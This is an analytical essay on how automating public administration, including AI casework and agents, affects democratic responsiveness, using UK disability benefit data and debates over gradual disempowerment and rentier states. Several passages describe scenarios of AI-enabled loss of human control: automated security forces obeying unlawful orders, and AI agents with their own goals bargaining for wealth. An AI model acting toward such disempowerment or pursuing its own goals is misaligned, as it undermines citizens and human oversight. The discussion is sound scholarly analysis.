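# Automation of public administration and democratic responsiveness

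## How citizens' wishes reach a government decision

Governments in many countries now use software, including AI systems, for work that officials used to do, such as deciding who gets a benefit, choosing people to investigate, drafting rules, and reading public comments on those rules. When software makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, this is usually called automated decision-making. Scholars disagree about how these uses of software affect a democracy in which elections continue as before and nobody seizes power. Following the disagreement requires some understanding of how citizens' wishes reach an official decision, and it is easiest to start with a decision that people still make.

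### A refused claim

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a benefit in England and Wales that helps with the extra costs of long-term disability or illness. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis applies for it. She returns a form, a health professional from an assessment company examines her case, and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refuses the claim.

The case manager applied a test that others had written. Parliament passed the law, ministers filled in the detail, and the department turned it into guidance. Political scientists call this the chain of delegation. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), a comparison of 17 West European countries edited by Kaare Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman, divides it into four stages: voters to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, delegation within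 the cabinet, and ministers to civil servants. In theory, then, the refusal traces back through these four stages to the voters, who may include the applicant herself.

Explanations go in the opposite direction: the case manager answers to superiors, they answer to the minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to voters. In July 2025, for instance, an MP asked how many disability benefit appeals had been decided in the claimant's favour in the past year. The minister, Stephen Timms (2025), replied five days later in *Social Security Benefits*, directing the MP to a published table.

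The claimant has a shorter route. She can ask DWP to reconsider and, if that fails, appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Of every 100, 54 were awards. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20, appealed against 7 and won 3 at a hearing. Tribunals found for the claimant in 65% of the cases they heard. Neither the 3% nor the 65% measures how often DWP gets a claim right. The 65% covers only people who persisted through two rounds, who probably have stronger cases than those who gave up, and the 3% leaves out people who gave up but would have won.

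### Responsiveness and accountability

Responsiveness is the degree to which a government's actions change when citizens' wants or needs change. G. Bingham Powell's *The Quality of Democracy* (2004) also requires that the democratic process induce the government to form and carry out the policies citizens want. A government that merely happened to share its citizens' preferences would not meet this definition, because its policies would no longer match those preferences once they changed.

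When a public service changes in the way citizens want, it is hard to establish why. Claimants of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) want quicker reconsiderations, and they have been getting them. The median wait was 87 days in October 2025 and 79 in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* page, and DWP's figures show a wait of 43 days for new claims by April. The minister linked the improvement to extra decision-making staff, but it is unknown whether complaints, MPs' questions or an internal target led to the extra staff. Some of the queue may also have moved to the tribunals. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 52% more PIP appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier.

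Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers possible consequences essential, because without them the actor is only providing information. He also distinguishes accountability from responsiveness by timing, since the actor accounts for its conduct afterwards, while the public's preferences inform that conduct beforehand.

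A government department can be fully accountable without being at all responsive. The Department for Work and Pensions could publish every criterion, give each refused claimant full reasons, answer every MP and obey every tribunal, and still run a benefit whose test most people think too harsh. An official who quietly bends a rule for whoever asks, and explains it to nobody, is responsive but not accountable. Accountability should sometimes limit responsiveness, as when a court restores an unpopular person's lawful payment against the public's wishes.

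### How citizens correct a government

Elections affect policy as a whole and rarely a single case. For an election to change the PIP test, voters need an opinion about the test, some knowledge of what the government has done, and enough concern about the issue for it to affect a vote that also reflects their views on taxes, hospitals and the candidates. The winners then need the power to change what the agency does. Any of these steps can fail, and Powell lists control over information, incoherent party programmes and election results that misrepresent the voters among the reasons.

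Consultation gathers views before the decision. It works only if the question is still open, the respondents include the people affected, and an official reads the replies and can act on them. In the interim report of the Timms Review, an official review of PIP, the reviewers promise to examine whether the benefit reflects the needs of disabled people today, which is a question about responsiveness. But consultation has no sanction behind it, as Bovens points out, so an agency can proceed without changing its plans.

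The press can punish officials informally, through bad publicity. To do so it needs facts, from published figures, leaks or people willing to tell their story, and an official with something to lose. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose reputation and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism. Auditors and ombudsmen also work largely by exposure. They can find mismanagement and propose a remedy, but most cannot enforce it themselves and depend on a parliament willing to press the minister.

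Courts and tribunals can review the individual cases that elections miss. To do so, they need reasons they can examine, independence from the department, the power to replace its decision, and a claimant able to bring the case. The claimant at least doesn't have to prove whether the assessor, the case manager or whoever wrote the guidance went wrong before she appeals. This spares her what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to an organisation's decision.

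Tribunals also need enough capacity to keep up with appeals, and Britain's social security tribunal is falling behind. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, it received 46,000 appeals of all kinds in April to June 2026 and closed 31,000. At the end of June it had 129,000 open cases, 63% more than a year earlier, and the cases it closed had taken 37 weeks on average. A successful appeal corrects only that claim, and the next case manager will read the rule the same way unless someone counts the rulings and changes the guidance.

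People can also refuse to cooperate by withholding taxes, striking, ignoring a rule or declining to hand over information. This works only if many people do it together and the government needs what they withhold. Much of their leverage comes from fiscal dependence, a government's need for revenue that its citizens' work and cooperation produce. The woman with arthritis may have some of this leverage as a worker and taxpayer, but she has almost none as a claimant.

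The remaining check is officials within the government, who can interpret an instruction narrowly, delay it or leak it if they think it is wrong. Andrew Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes an executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional bureaucracy, the executive has to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively and keep their justifications consistent, and some will refuse or disclose the plan. This channel requires officials who see individual cases and have the discretion to act on them. It also has the weakest claim to democratic legitimacy, because the officials are unelected and can use the same discretion to obstruct a policy that voters chose.

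### Discretion and burden

Discretion is the latitude a decision-maker has to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. For example, the PIP test is fixed but arthritis varies from day to day, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a bad week. Peterson draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that front-line officials in effect make policy through thousands of such judgements, under pressure of time and money.

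Rule changes can reduce officials' discretion without any software. Until April 2026 a PIP award could run from nine months to ten years, depending on the claimant's needs and how likely they were to change. Most new awards to people aged 25 or over now last four years, with a review after three. Whoever designs the procedure also has discretion. In 2019 DWP began contacting some claimants during reconsideration to collect further evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. DWP made this change, which it calls a new operational approach, without an election or a new law, and it probably mattered more to those claimants than most changes that require one.

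Procedure has a price for the citizen as well. Administrative burden is what dealing with government costs a person, and researchers usually divide it into three kinds of cost:

- **Learning costs** are the effort of finding out what exists and how to get it. A refused claimant has to discover that she cannot go straight to the tribunal, because DWP must reconsider first.
- **Compliance costs** are the forms, evidence, appointments and waiting. If the PIP form does not come back by the deadline, the claim fails automatically.
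- **Psychological costs** are the stress, stigma and loss of control. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* notes that a reconsideration can lower an existing award, so a claimant who thinks hers too small has to risk it to ask for more.

These burdens determine who gets a decision on the merits. Of the 4.0 million new PIP claims that DWP cleared in the five years to April 2026, about one in six never had an assessment. Some of those people withdrew or would not have qualified, but the paperwork will have stopped others. In July 2021 the share of reconsiderations that changed an award jumped. DWP attributes the jump mainly to claimants who had not returned their forms after it changed the time allowed. They had been refused for missing a deadline, but were not refused when DWP looked at their claims again.

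### Four kinds of automation

"Automation" covers systems that do quite different things to a decision like this one.

The oldest kind of automation is a fixed rule in code. For example, a program compares the date a form was due with the date it arrived, or multiplies a weekly rate by a number of weeks. The same facts always give the same answer, and in principle anyone can trace the answer to a line of the rule. People make the choices when they turn the law into instructions, not when each case is decided. A mistake in those instructions is repeated in every case it affects.

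A statistical risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as an error in a claim. Each claim gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, officials choose a threshold *t*, and the agency investigates when *s* ≥ *t*. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and that at some threshold the system flags 150 of them along with 5% of the 9,800 correct ones. Investigators then receive 640 claims, of which 490 are correct. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also lead to investigations of more people who had made none, so setting the threshold is a policy decision as well as a technical one. The investigator still makes the decision on a claim if they start from its facts, but not if a high score is enough to stop the payment.

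Language models, the systems behind chatbots, work on the text around a decision. Among their uses, Peterson lists drafting letters, summarising records, translating policy into working instructions and writing the code that carries them out. He adds that these models are probabilistic and can fail in opaque ways. A case manager who reads the whole file and uses the model's draft only to save typing still makes the decision. One who reads only a summary depends on what the model selected as important, and if it left out the sentence about the bad weeks, she can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. If the summary also recommends an outcome and she has forty more files waiting, she may do little more than sign it.

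An agent is a system, usually containing a language model, that plans and carries out a chain of actions. It could detect that a medical report is missing, request it, check the reply against other records, apply the test, write the letter and start the payment. A person may approve the result at the end, or see only the cases that the agent refers to them. Of the four kinds, agents are the most likely to reduce a person's decision to a formal sign-off, because each step depends on earlier steps that the person signing did not watch.

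Whatever a system is called, officials make a real decision only if they have the time, evidence and authority to reach a different result from the software's. How often they agree with the software is poor evidence of this, because they would agree almost every time if the system were excellent or if they were not paying attention. A better test would be to insert files with known mistakes and count how many the officials send back.

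### Where the views divide

Four views compete over what follows from this:

1. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes will stop serving them, much as rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can afford to neglect theirs.
2. Elections and law bind a government whoever pays for it, so automation changes the tools of the state and leaves its masters in place.
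3. Automation moves decisions beyond the reach of voters, because judgement passes from the officials who meet citizens to the people who design the software.
4. AI can make governments more responsive, by cutting the burden on claimants and letting officials take in far more of what the public tells them.

The first two views differ on whether a government's source of revenue determines whom it serves. The second and third differ on whether courts, the press and voters can find and reverse a faulty automated decision, and whether voters blame anyone who stands for election for it. The third and fourth differ on whether the technology does more for the state and the companies that supply it or for citizens, who can now use AI themselves to claim, appeal and object. All four views depend on how much of government is actually automated and on whether a democracy could keep holding elections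 that no longer had much effect.

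## The view that a state which stops needing its citizens stops serving them

Citizens influence a government by voting, and also by supplying things it can't do without: taxes, work, soldiers and a general willingness to obey the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this second kind of influence without anyone touching the vote. Their paper also covers the economy and culture, and its worst case is human extinction, but the part about states can stand by itself. It runs roughly like this:

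1. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need citizens' taxes, labour, military service and voluntary compliance.
2. This need matters a great deal, perhaps more than the vote.
3. AI can supply or replace each of the things that governments need from citizens.
4. Competition between states, lower costs and the wish for control will lead governments to use AI in this way, whether or not anyone wants the political result.
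5. As they do so, it costs a government less to ignore its citizens.
6. Elections won't make up for the lost pressure.

If all six hold, governments become less responsive while elections continue.

The evidence for the second premise is historical. States that needed educated workers built schools, and states that needed motivated armies extended political rights to the people who served in them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly for this pattern, and they think investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. This history is decent evidence that need helped create political rights, but weaker evidence that rights lapse once the need has gone, because courts, parties and habit may preserve a right long after the original reason for it has disappeared.

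The case for the sixth premise rests on predictions that politicians would rely on AI for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is, that citizens would find government too complex to criticise, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy. People who trust elections and law to bind a government reject this premise first.

### What a government needs from its citizens

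Taxes are the clearest example of a state's need for its citizens. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital, has been around 60% in the United States for over a century. A government that relies on taxing wages has good reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. This dependence would end only if AI produced a large part of the country's output and the government managed to tax the profits. If the government failed to tax them, it would become poorer rather than more independent. The profits would also have to come from something other than sales to the public, since consumers without money can't buy anything. Kulveit and colleagues think this is possible in an economy where most activity serves AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure.

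Governments also need people to run them, and a minister who depends on thousands of officials has to keep most of them willing to cooperate. AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't act on personal convictions or build up a power base. They also don't take bribes, so replacing officials with them would bring citizens some benefit. To remove the dependence on staff, AI would have to handle unusual cases as well as routine ones, and any official's approval would have to be a formality. The engineers who maintained the software could still refuse an order, but a minister would have far fewer people to persuade or replace.

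Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They come from the population, so if a government harms too much of it, they may overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Individuals or whole units can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Better surveillance wouldn't remove this restraint, because somebody would still have to make the arrests. The restraint would disappear only if AI controlled machines that could detain people, disperse crowds and hold buildings, and those machines obeyed whoever gave the order, lawful or not. A government could probably escape the restraint well before it had replaced every soldier, since it would need only enough machines to defeat those who refused. Machines that rejected unlawful orders, or that needed approval from several authorities, would preserve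 some of the restraint.

Citizens' last resort is unrest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced enough AI could predict a protest movement and shut it down before it exerted any real pressure. The system would have to notice the movement while it was small and identify the people who mattered in it, without raising so many false alarms that it angered everyone else. Strikes are easier to defeat, because AI only has to do the strikers' work. Citizens could also withdraw their everyday cooperation. Most people pay their taxes and follow rules without being forced, and no government could afford to police them all if they stopped. AI would have to make detection and enforcement cheap enough for a government to do so.

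### The comparison with oil states

AI has not yet freed any government from needing its citizens, so the argument draws on studies of oil-rich countries. Rent is income from owning something, such as an oilfield, rather than from work. The term "rentier state" got its present meaning from Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran, which defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) lists four features of such a state: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people are involved in generating it, and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil brought in more than 90% of government revenue and employed 2 to 3% of the labour force. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, still defines rents in nearly the same way.

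Revenue from AI only partly fits this definition. It could meet the condition that few people generate the income. But a government that taxed domestic AI companies on their sales to domestic businesses would be living on internal rent, which Beblawi says does not make a rentier economy, however large it is. He argues that internal rent requires a strong domestic productive sector, and therefore a productive class of people alongside the rentiers. Full automation would undercut this argument, because the productive sector could then consist largely of machines.

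The condition that the government receives the money is harder to meet. AI profits go first to companies, and a government that depended on taxing a few of them might have to please those companies instead of its citizens. A country that imported its AI could be even worse off, because it would lose the taxes on wages while the profits went abroad.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) separated several mechanisms by which oil money might weaken democracy, which earlier writers had conflated. It found that oil was associated with less democracy across 113 states, whereas *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect.

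The best-known mechanism is taxation. Oil-rich governments tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in government. The idea comes from historians of early modern England and France, who have traced demands for representation to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted that it applied to the Middle East, where heavy taxation had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

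This mechanism doesn't apply well to AI. It explains why people without representation might not ask for it, but citizens of a democracy already have it, and those who had lost their jobs to AI would have more reason than before to make demands. Kulveit and colleagues need to show instead that a government loses less by ignoring people who pay little tax. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from untaxed citizens being passive.

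Oil money can also buy loyalty. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the government buy land from notable families at prices that Beblawi calls hardly related to its market value. This mechanism carries over to AI more easily. If most people lived on payments funded by taxes on AI, they would lose the leverage they once had as taxpayers, and the government would gain economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore worry that redistribution would solve an economic problem by making a political one worse. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, accepts the comparison with rentier states but concludes that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. The form of the payments would matter too, because an equal sum that the law guarantees to everyone buys a ruler less loyalty than a land deal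 he can offer to one family and refuse to another.

AI could enable repression even more than oil wealth does. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford to spend more on internal security. Oil can pay for weapons and salaries, but the government still needs people who are willing to use the weapons. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979, but a revolution still overthrew the shah that year. AI could supply the force as well as the money, which would make a government less dependent on the willingness of its soldiers and police.

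Ross describes two further mechanisms. Oil-rich governments may use their wealth to keep independent groups from forming, and oil-based growth may not bring the education and specialised work that tend to make people better organised and harder to ignore. Rich democracies already have unions, associations and educated publics, so AI would have to weaken these to have a similar effect. It might do so by making union members' work unnecessary, or by giving governments less reason to pay for schools.

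### The lost reason to invest in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) centre their version of the argument on a state's reason to invest in its citizens. They think powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) care about ordinary people for two reasons: people offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. A government that pays for schools, roads and reliable courts gets a more productive population to tax. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the government would get a better return from investing in AI and its infrastructure.

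A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but the government will have lost its incentive to fund the schools. They also expect the effect to be stronger than any that oil has produced, because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. AI doesn't run out, and it keeps improving.

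Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* is mostly about ordinary people losing their leverage over the people who own or govern the AI, who probably stay in charge for a while. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* also takes seriously the possibility that even the owners and ministers lose control to AI systems. The remedies differ accordingly. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions, and they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive and that individuals control themselves, so that people remain worth investing in. Kulveit and colleagues list many possible measures but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

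I think the emphasis on investing in citizens for future returns explains less than it first appears to. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who offer little future return, probably in part because they vote. Drago and Laine concede a similar point about Norway, which gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and whose people have plainly benefited. They credit the strong democracy and capable bureaucracy that Norway had before it found oil, and doubt that many countries could repeat its success.

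Autocracies raise a similar difficulty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children per 1,000 live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. (The statement in *Position* that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with these figures.) *The Intelligence Curse* draws the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies by the threat of revolt. If so, that generosity depended on people's ability to endanger the ruler rather than on their value as taxpayers.

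Drago and Laine answer that AI would remove the threat as well, because a state could spot nearly every challenge early and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument depend, for autocracies at least, more on replacing soldiers and police than on the change in revenue.

### Why governments would do it anyway

A government could lose its dependence on citizens without wanting to. A finance ministry might automate casework because it is cheaper, and a defence ministry might buy autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Each decision could be sensible by itself, and neither ministry would have reason to consider the influence that citizens lose. A country that held back would preserve its citizens' influence but become less powerful itself. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least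 say, so they think limits on AI need international coordination.

Drago and Laine take a more general model from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. In the model, each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only those competitive enough survive conflict with other states. A new technology can allow a better society than any before it and still leave people worse off, if it also allows a harsher society that outcompetes the better one. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron could equip much of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread and inequality fell. On this view, AI could resemble bronze, with military strength coming from whoever owns the machines.

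The pressure to automate is uneven, though. An army that falls behind may lose a war, but a benefits agency has no foreign rival and faces pressure only through its budget. A state that automates its army to keep up with foreign enemies doesn't have to automate its police. Kulveit and colleagues also list the appeal of officials who never challenge authority as an incentive to automate. A government that adopted AI for that reason would intend at least part of the result.

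### How much labour AI would have to replace

Both works assume that AI will eventually do most of what people do for pay. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Drago and Laine mention another of the economists' scenarios, in which the share falls sharply and then levels off. Wages also drop in that scenario but later recover. So if AI remains unable to do some tasks, workers may become valuable again, and a government that taxes them would regain much of its reason to look after them.

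Drago and Laine also expect regulation, costs, unions and sceptical managers to slow automation, and robots to arrive later than software that can do office work. A government might therefore stop needing most of its clerks while still needing nurses, builders and soldiers.

AI wouldn't have to replace every worker, however. The Arab oil states that Beblawi described needed very few workers to produce their wealth. If AI left 5% of people doing work that a government couldn't do without, those people would have a great deal of leverage and the other 95% would have to rely mainly on their votes. Good pay in the first years of automation also wouldn't show whether Kulveit and colleagues are right, because wages rise before they collapse in the model they use.

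## The view that elections and law bind governments whoever pays for them

Because citizens can vote for someone else, politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to serve them that doesn't depend on their taxes or labour. On this view, that reason is enough. A vote counts the same however much tax the voter pays, and a court order binds a minister whether wages or AI profits fund the ministry. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make perhaps the fullest case for this view in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage a far future with advanced AI, and they count both elections and the separation of powers as part of democracy.

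### The comparison with Marx

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real trends in industrial economies, including pressure on wages, the accumulation of capital and the concentration of power, and he projected that they would lead to a crisis. Since then, wages have risen far above their level in his day, inequality has fallen and political power has spread. Goldstein and Salib think Marx went wrong because he didn't account for how institutions would respond. Property rights and freedom of contract encouraged growth, and democratic governments built welfare states for the people whom growth would otherwise have left behind.

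British figures fit this story well. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. (A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same income, and 1 means one person has all of it.) Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, close to the peak. That year Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Between then and 1927, taxes rose from about 8% of national product to about 19%.

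The same history is less reassuring about AI, though. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the fall in inequality partly to redistribution and partly to a growing share of skilled workers, whose skills AI might make much less valuable. Britain also industrialised before most of its people could vote. After the Reform Act of 1832, 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not. Working men got the vote only after decades of riots and agitation, so the institutions that Marx underestimated changed partly because people without votes could threaten them.

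### Five arguments for democracy

Goldstein and Salib take five standard arguments for democracy and ask how well each would hold up under advanced AI.

People who hold this view concede that AI would weaken the argument that elections lead to better-informed decisions. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. If AI made each voter 99% accurate, a majority would be only slightly more accurate than a single voter. And if everyone consulted the same AI, they would tend to make the same mistakes, which adding more voters would not correct.

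The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power. A leader has to satisfy a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to keep him in office. With £1 billion to spend and 1,000 supporters to please, he can give each of them £1 million. If he needs 10 million voters, the same money comes to £100 each, and he does better by spending it on roads or schools worth £150 to each voter. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this. The calculation doesn't depend on who paid the £1 billion, so if the model is right, a leader who needs votes has a reason to serve people who pay no tax.

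Elections also let people correct errors. Voters can remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and who is in charge. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the future, because policy will be more uncertain and a bad ruler could entrench himself for longer.

They make a similar argument about compromise. Voting, debate and individual rights let people with conflicting values live together, and a future population that included AIs and cognitively enhanced humans might disagree about more things and have more destructive weapons. The remaining argument, that democracy lets the rich make a believable promise to redistribute, is explained below.

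Several of these are reasons to want democracy rather than reasons to expect it to last. If a dictator could entrench himself more easily, democracy would be more valuable but also in more danger. Goldstein and Salib's case that democracy will hold depends mainly on leaders' incentives, and therefore on the arguments about public goods and redistribution.

### Voters who earn nothing

People who hold this view reply to Kulveit and colleagues that voters don't want to starve. If AI displaced a large share of workers, much of the electorate would demand redistribution, and democratic governments usually respond to such pressure with taxes and transfers.

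Retired people are the nearest existing example, and rich democracies spend heavily on them. This is good evidence that people can keep their influence as voters after they lose their value as workers. It's weaker evidence about what would happen if a whole population lost that value. Today's pensioners worked and paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Pensioners also have working children who would object if the government stopped paying. Other people who can't work, such as disabled claimants who are refused benefits, often have a harder time. That would make sense if numbers and turnout mattered more than work, but it also shows that having a vote doesn't guarantee good treatment.

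*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may lose their incentive to put citizens first. The critic expects power to pass to a few owners, executives and officials, and doubts that they would lose control too unless the AI systems were pursuing the wrong goals. He also thinks people could keep most of the income from AI, if necessary by taxing AI earnings at more than 50%. So that people don't depend on the government every year, he suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns.

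Kulveit replied that both taxes and property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than before. The critic asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right, and it is missing from the pensioner comparison. Pensioners do well while the government keeps its promises, but they have little to fall back on if it doesn't, and a society without paid work would put nearly everyone in that position.

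Goldstein and Salib argue that the state would still depend on its citizens because they would own the AI. Owners could refuse to pay tax or threaten to halt production, which would cost the government revenue just as a strike does now. This gives ordinary people leverage only if they own some of the AI. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, but people would then gain this leverage only after redistribution, so voters would have to get the government to start it.

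Goldstein and Salib believe that votes could bind a government even if one private company owned all the AI. A leader needs a majority, the majority would gain from heavily taxing the company or seizing it, and the owners would be too few to win a vote against it. Growth would suffer, but Goldstein and Salib think the arrangement would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the wealth. They cite Norway and the high tax rates that liberal societies have long imposed on top earners.

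This answers the claim that a majority would have no power over AI profits, but that power could be difficult to use. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's, so taxes on capital would have to replace a lot of revenue. Capital can move abroad, and a country that imports its AI can't seize a company based elsewhere. Dorrell also cites an International Monetary Fund study that modelled a 15% tax on capital income using data on British households. Many households came out ahead, but the income lost across all households was more than twice the revenue the tax raised. A majority might reasonably vote for the tax anyway. Owners of capital would then have a strong reason to influence the government and a lot of money to spend on doing so.

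Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work would lose its value at all. If AI labour is scarce and there is plenty of valuable work for it, businesses may do better to leave less valuable tasks to people, and may pay them well. They accept that this would fail if AI competed with people for the resources people need to survive, or if people became so much less capable than AI that communicating with them cost more than their work was worth.

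### If nobody can revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites gave poor people the vote is awkward for anyone who thinks that democracy will hold. They treat it as a game between a rich elite, which sets taxes, and a poor majority, which can overthrow it. Suppose that 100 people share an income of £100,000 a year, with £500 going to each of 80 poor people and £3,000 to each of 20 rich ones. The game then works like this:

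1. A revolution destroys part of the economy, say 40%, and the poor divide the rest. Each gets £750 a year, so revolting is better than doing nothing. But the poor can organise a revolt only in some years.
2. In a threatening year the elite could offer a generous transfer. A 60% tax shared out equally would raise each poor person's income to £800.
3. The poor know that the elite will stop paying when the danger passes. If they can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite pays only in those years, their income averages £530. Revolution still looks better.
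4. So the elite extends the vote. The poor are the majority, they set the tax themselves, and they get £800 every year, including the years when they couldn't have revolted.

The vote matters in this model because it turns a temporary threat of revolt into a permanent transfer. If the poor could threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, the elite could keep power by paying them each time, and the poor would average £770 without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before a real democracy.

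AI might permanently remove the threat of revolt. In the model, an existing democracy would then carry on as before, and the poor would still get their £800. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume this result, because in their model nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. They explain in a note that coups do happen, and that excluding people becomes relatively difficult once political parties have formed. The model can't show whether it would stay difficult after AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

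Goldstein and Salib have three answers. They doubt that the threat would disappear, because new technology might also put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, which would give leaders more to fear. They add that AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth from the leaders who relied on them. Finally, they say that peaceful ways to settle disputes become more valuable as war becomes more destructive.

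None of these is a very convincing defence of voters. A few people with terrible weapons can threaten a government without representing the majority, and a frightened government may prefer surveillance to redistribution. AI agents that bargained with a leader would do so for themselves, and ordinary people would benefit only if the same transfers happened to cover them. The value of peace gives a leader no reason to share power with people who can't start a war.

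A better answer is that taking power from voters is difficult even when they can't revolt. Someone has to organise it, judges and rival politicians may resist, and the rich don't all have the same interests. But the owners of AI would save on taxes by taking that power, and they would have more reason to try if a majority taxed AI as heavily as Goldstein and Salib expect. Automated police and soldiers would also make the attempt easier.

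Kulveit's reply in the forum exchange offers Britain's monarchy as an example of formal power without real power: officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how they spend the money. Another commenter objected that kings gave up their power only after bloodshed or the threat of it. The objection is fair, but it offers voters little reassurance, because monarchs lost their power to people who could defeat them, and voters in an automated state might likewise be left with only formal power.

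### Strong democracies and other countries

The claim that established democracies will survive AI is much easier to defend than the claim that democracy will survive or spread everywhere. Goldstein and Salib mostly defend the first claim, discussing what happens "if AI advances happen in liberal societies", where elections, separated powers and rights already make it hard for any one institution to dominate. The forum critic adds that people would see a gradual loss of influence as it happened and could respond then, with AI's help. That's plausible where opposition parties, courts and a free press can still act on what people notice, but it assumes people would notice before those institutions had weakened too far.

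New democracies are more fragile. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 but took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. Inequality also seems to matter. In a later model, Acemoglu and Robinson find that societies with intermediate inequality consolidate democracy and redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones. So a strong democracy might weaken during the transition if AI profits went to a few people before voters had taxed them.

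The commitment model implies poor prospects for citizens who don't yet have the vote. A passage from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, quoted on the blog *Thought Provokers*, lists strikes, demonstrations, riots and, at the extreme, revolution among the threats that can force an elite to democratise. It adds that the elite can respond with repression instead. An autocrat with automated factories and police would have less to fear from all of these threats, and repression would cost him less.

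Acemoglu and Robinson consider the threat of revolution the major factor in giving poorer people the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but they accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed to democracy, especially to votes for women. A faction in an automated autocracy might still extend the vote to win support against its rivals, but popular support would help it less if machines did the fighting.

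## The view that automation moves decisions beyond the reach of voters

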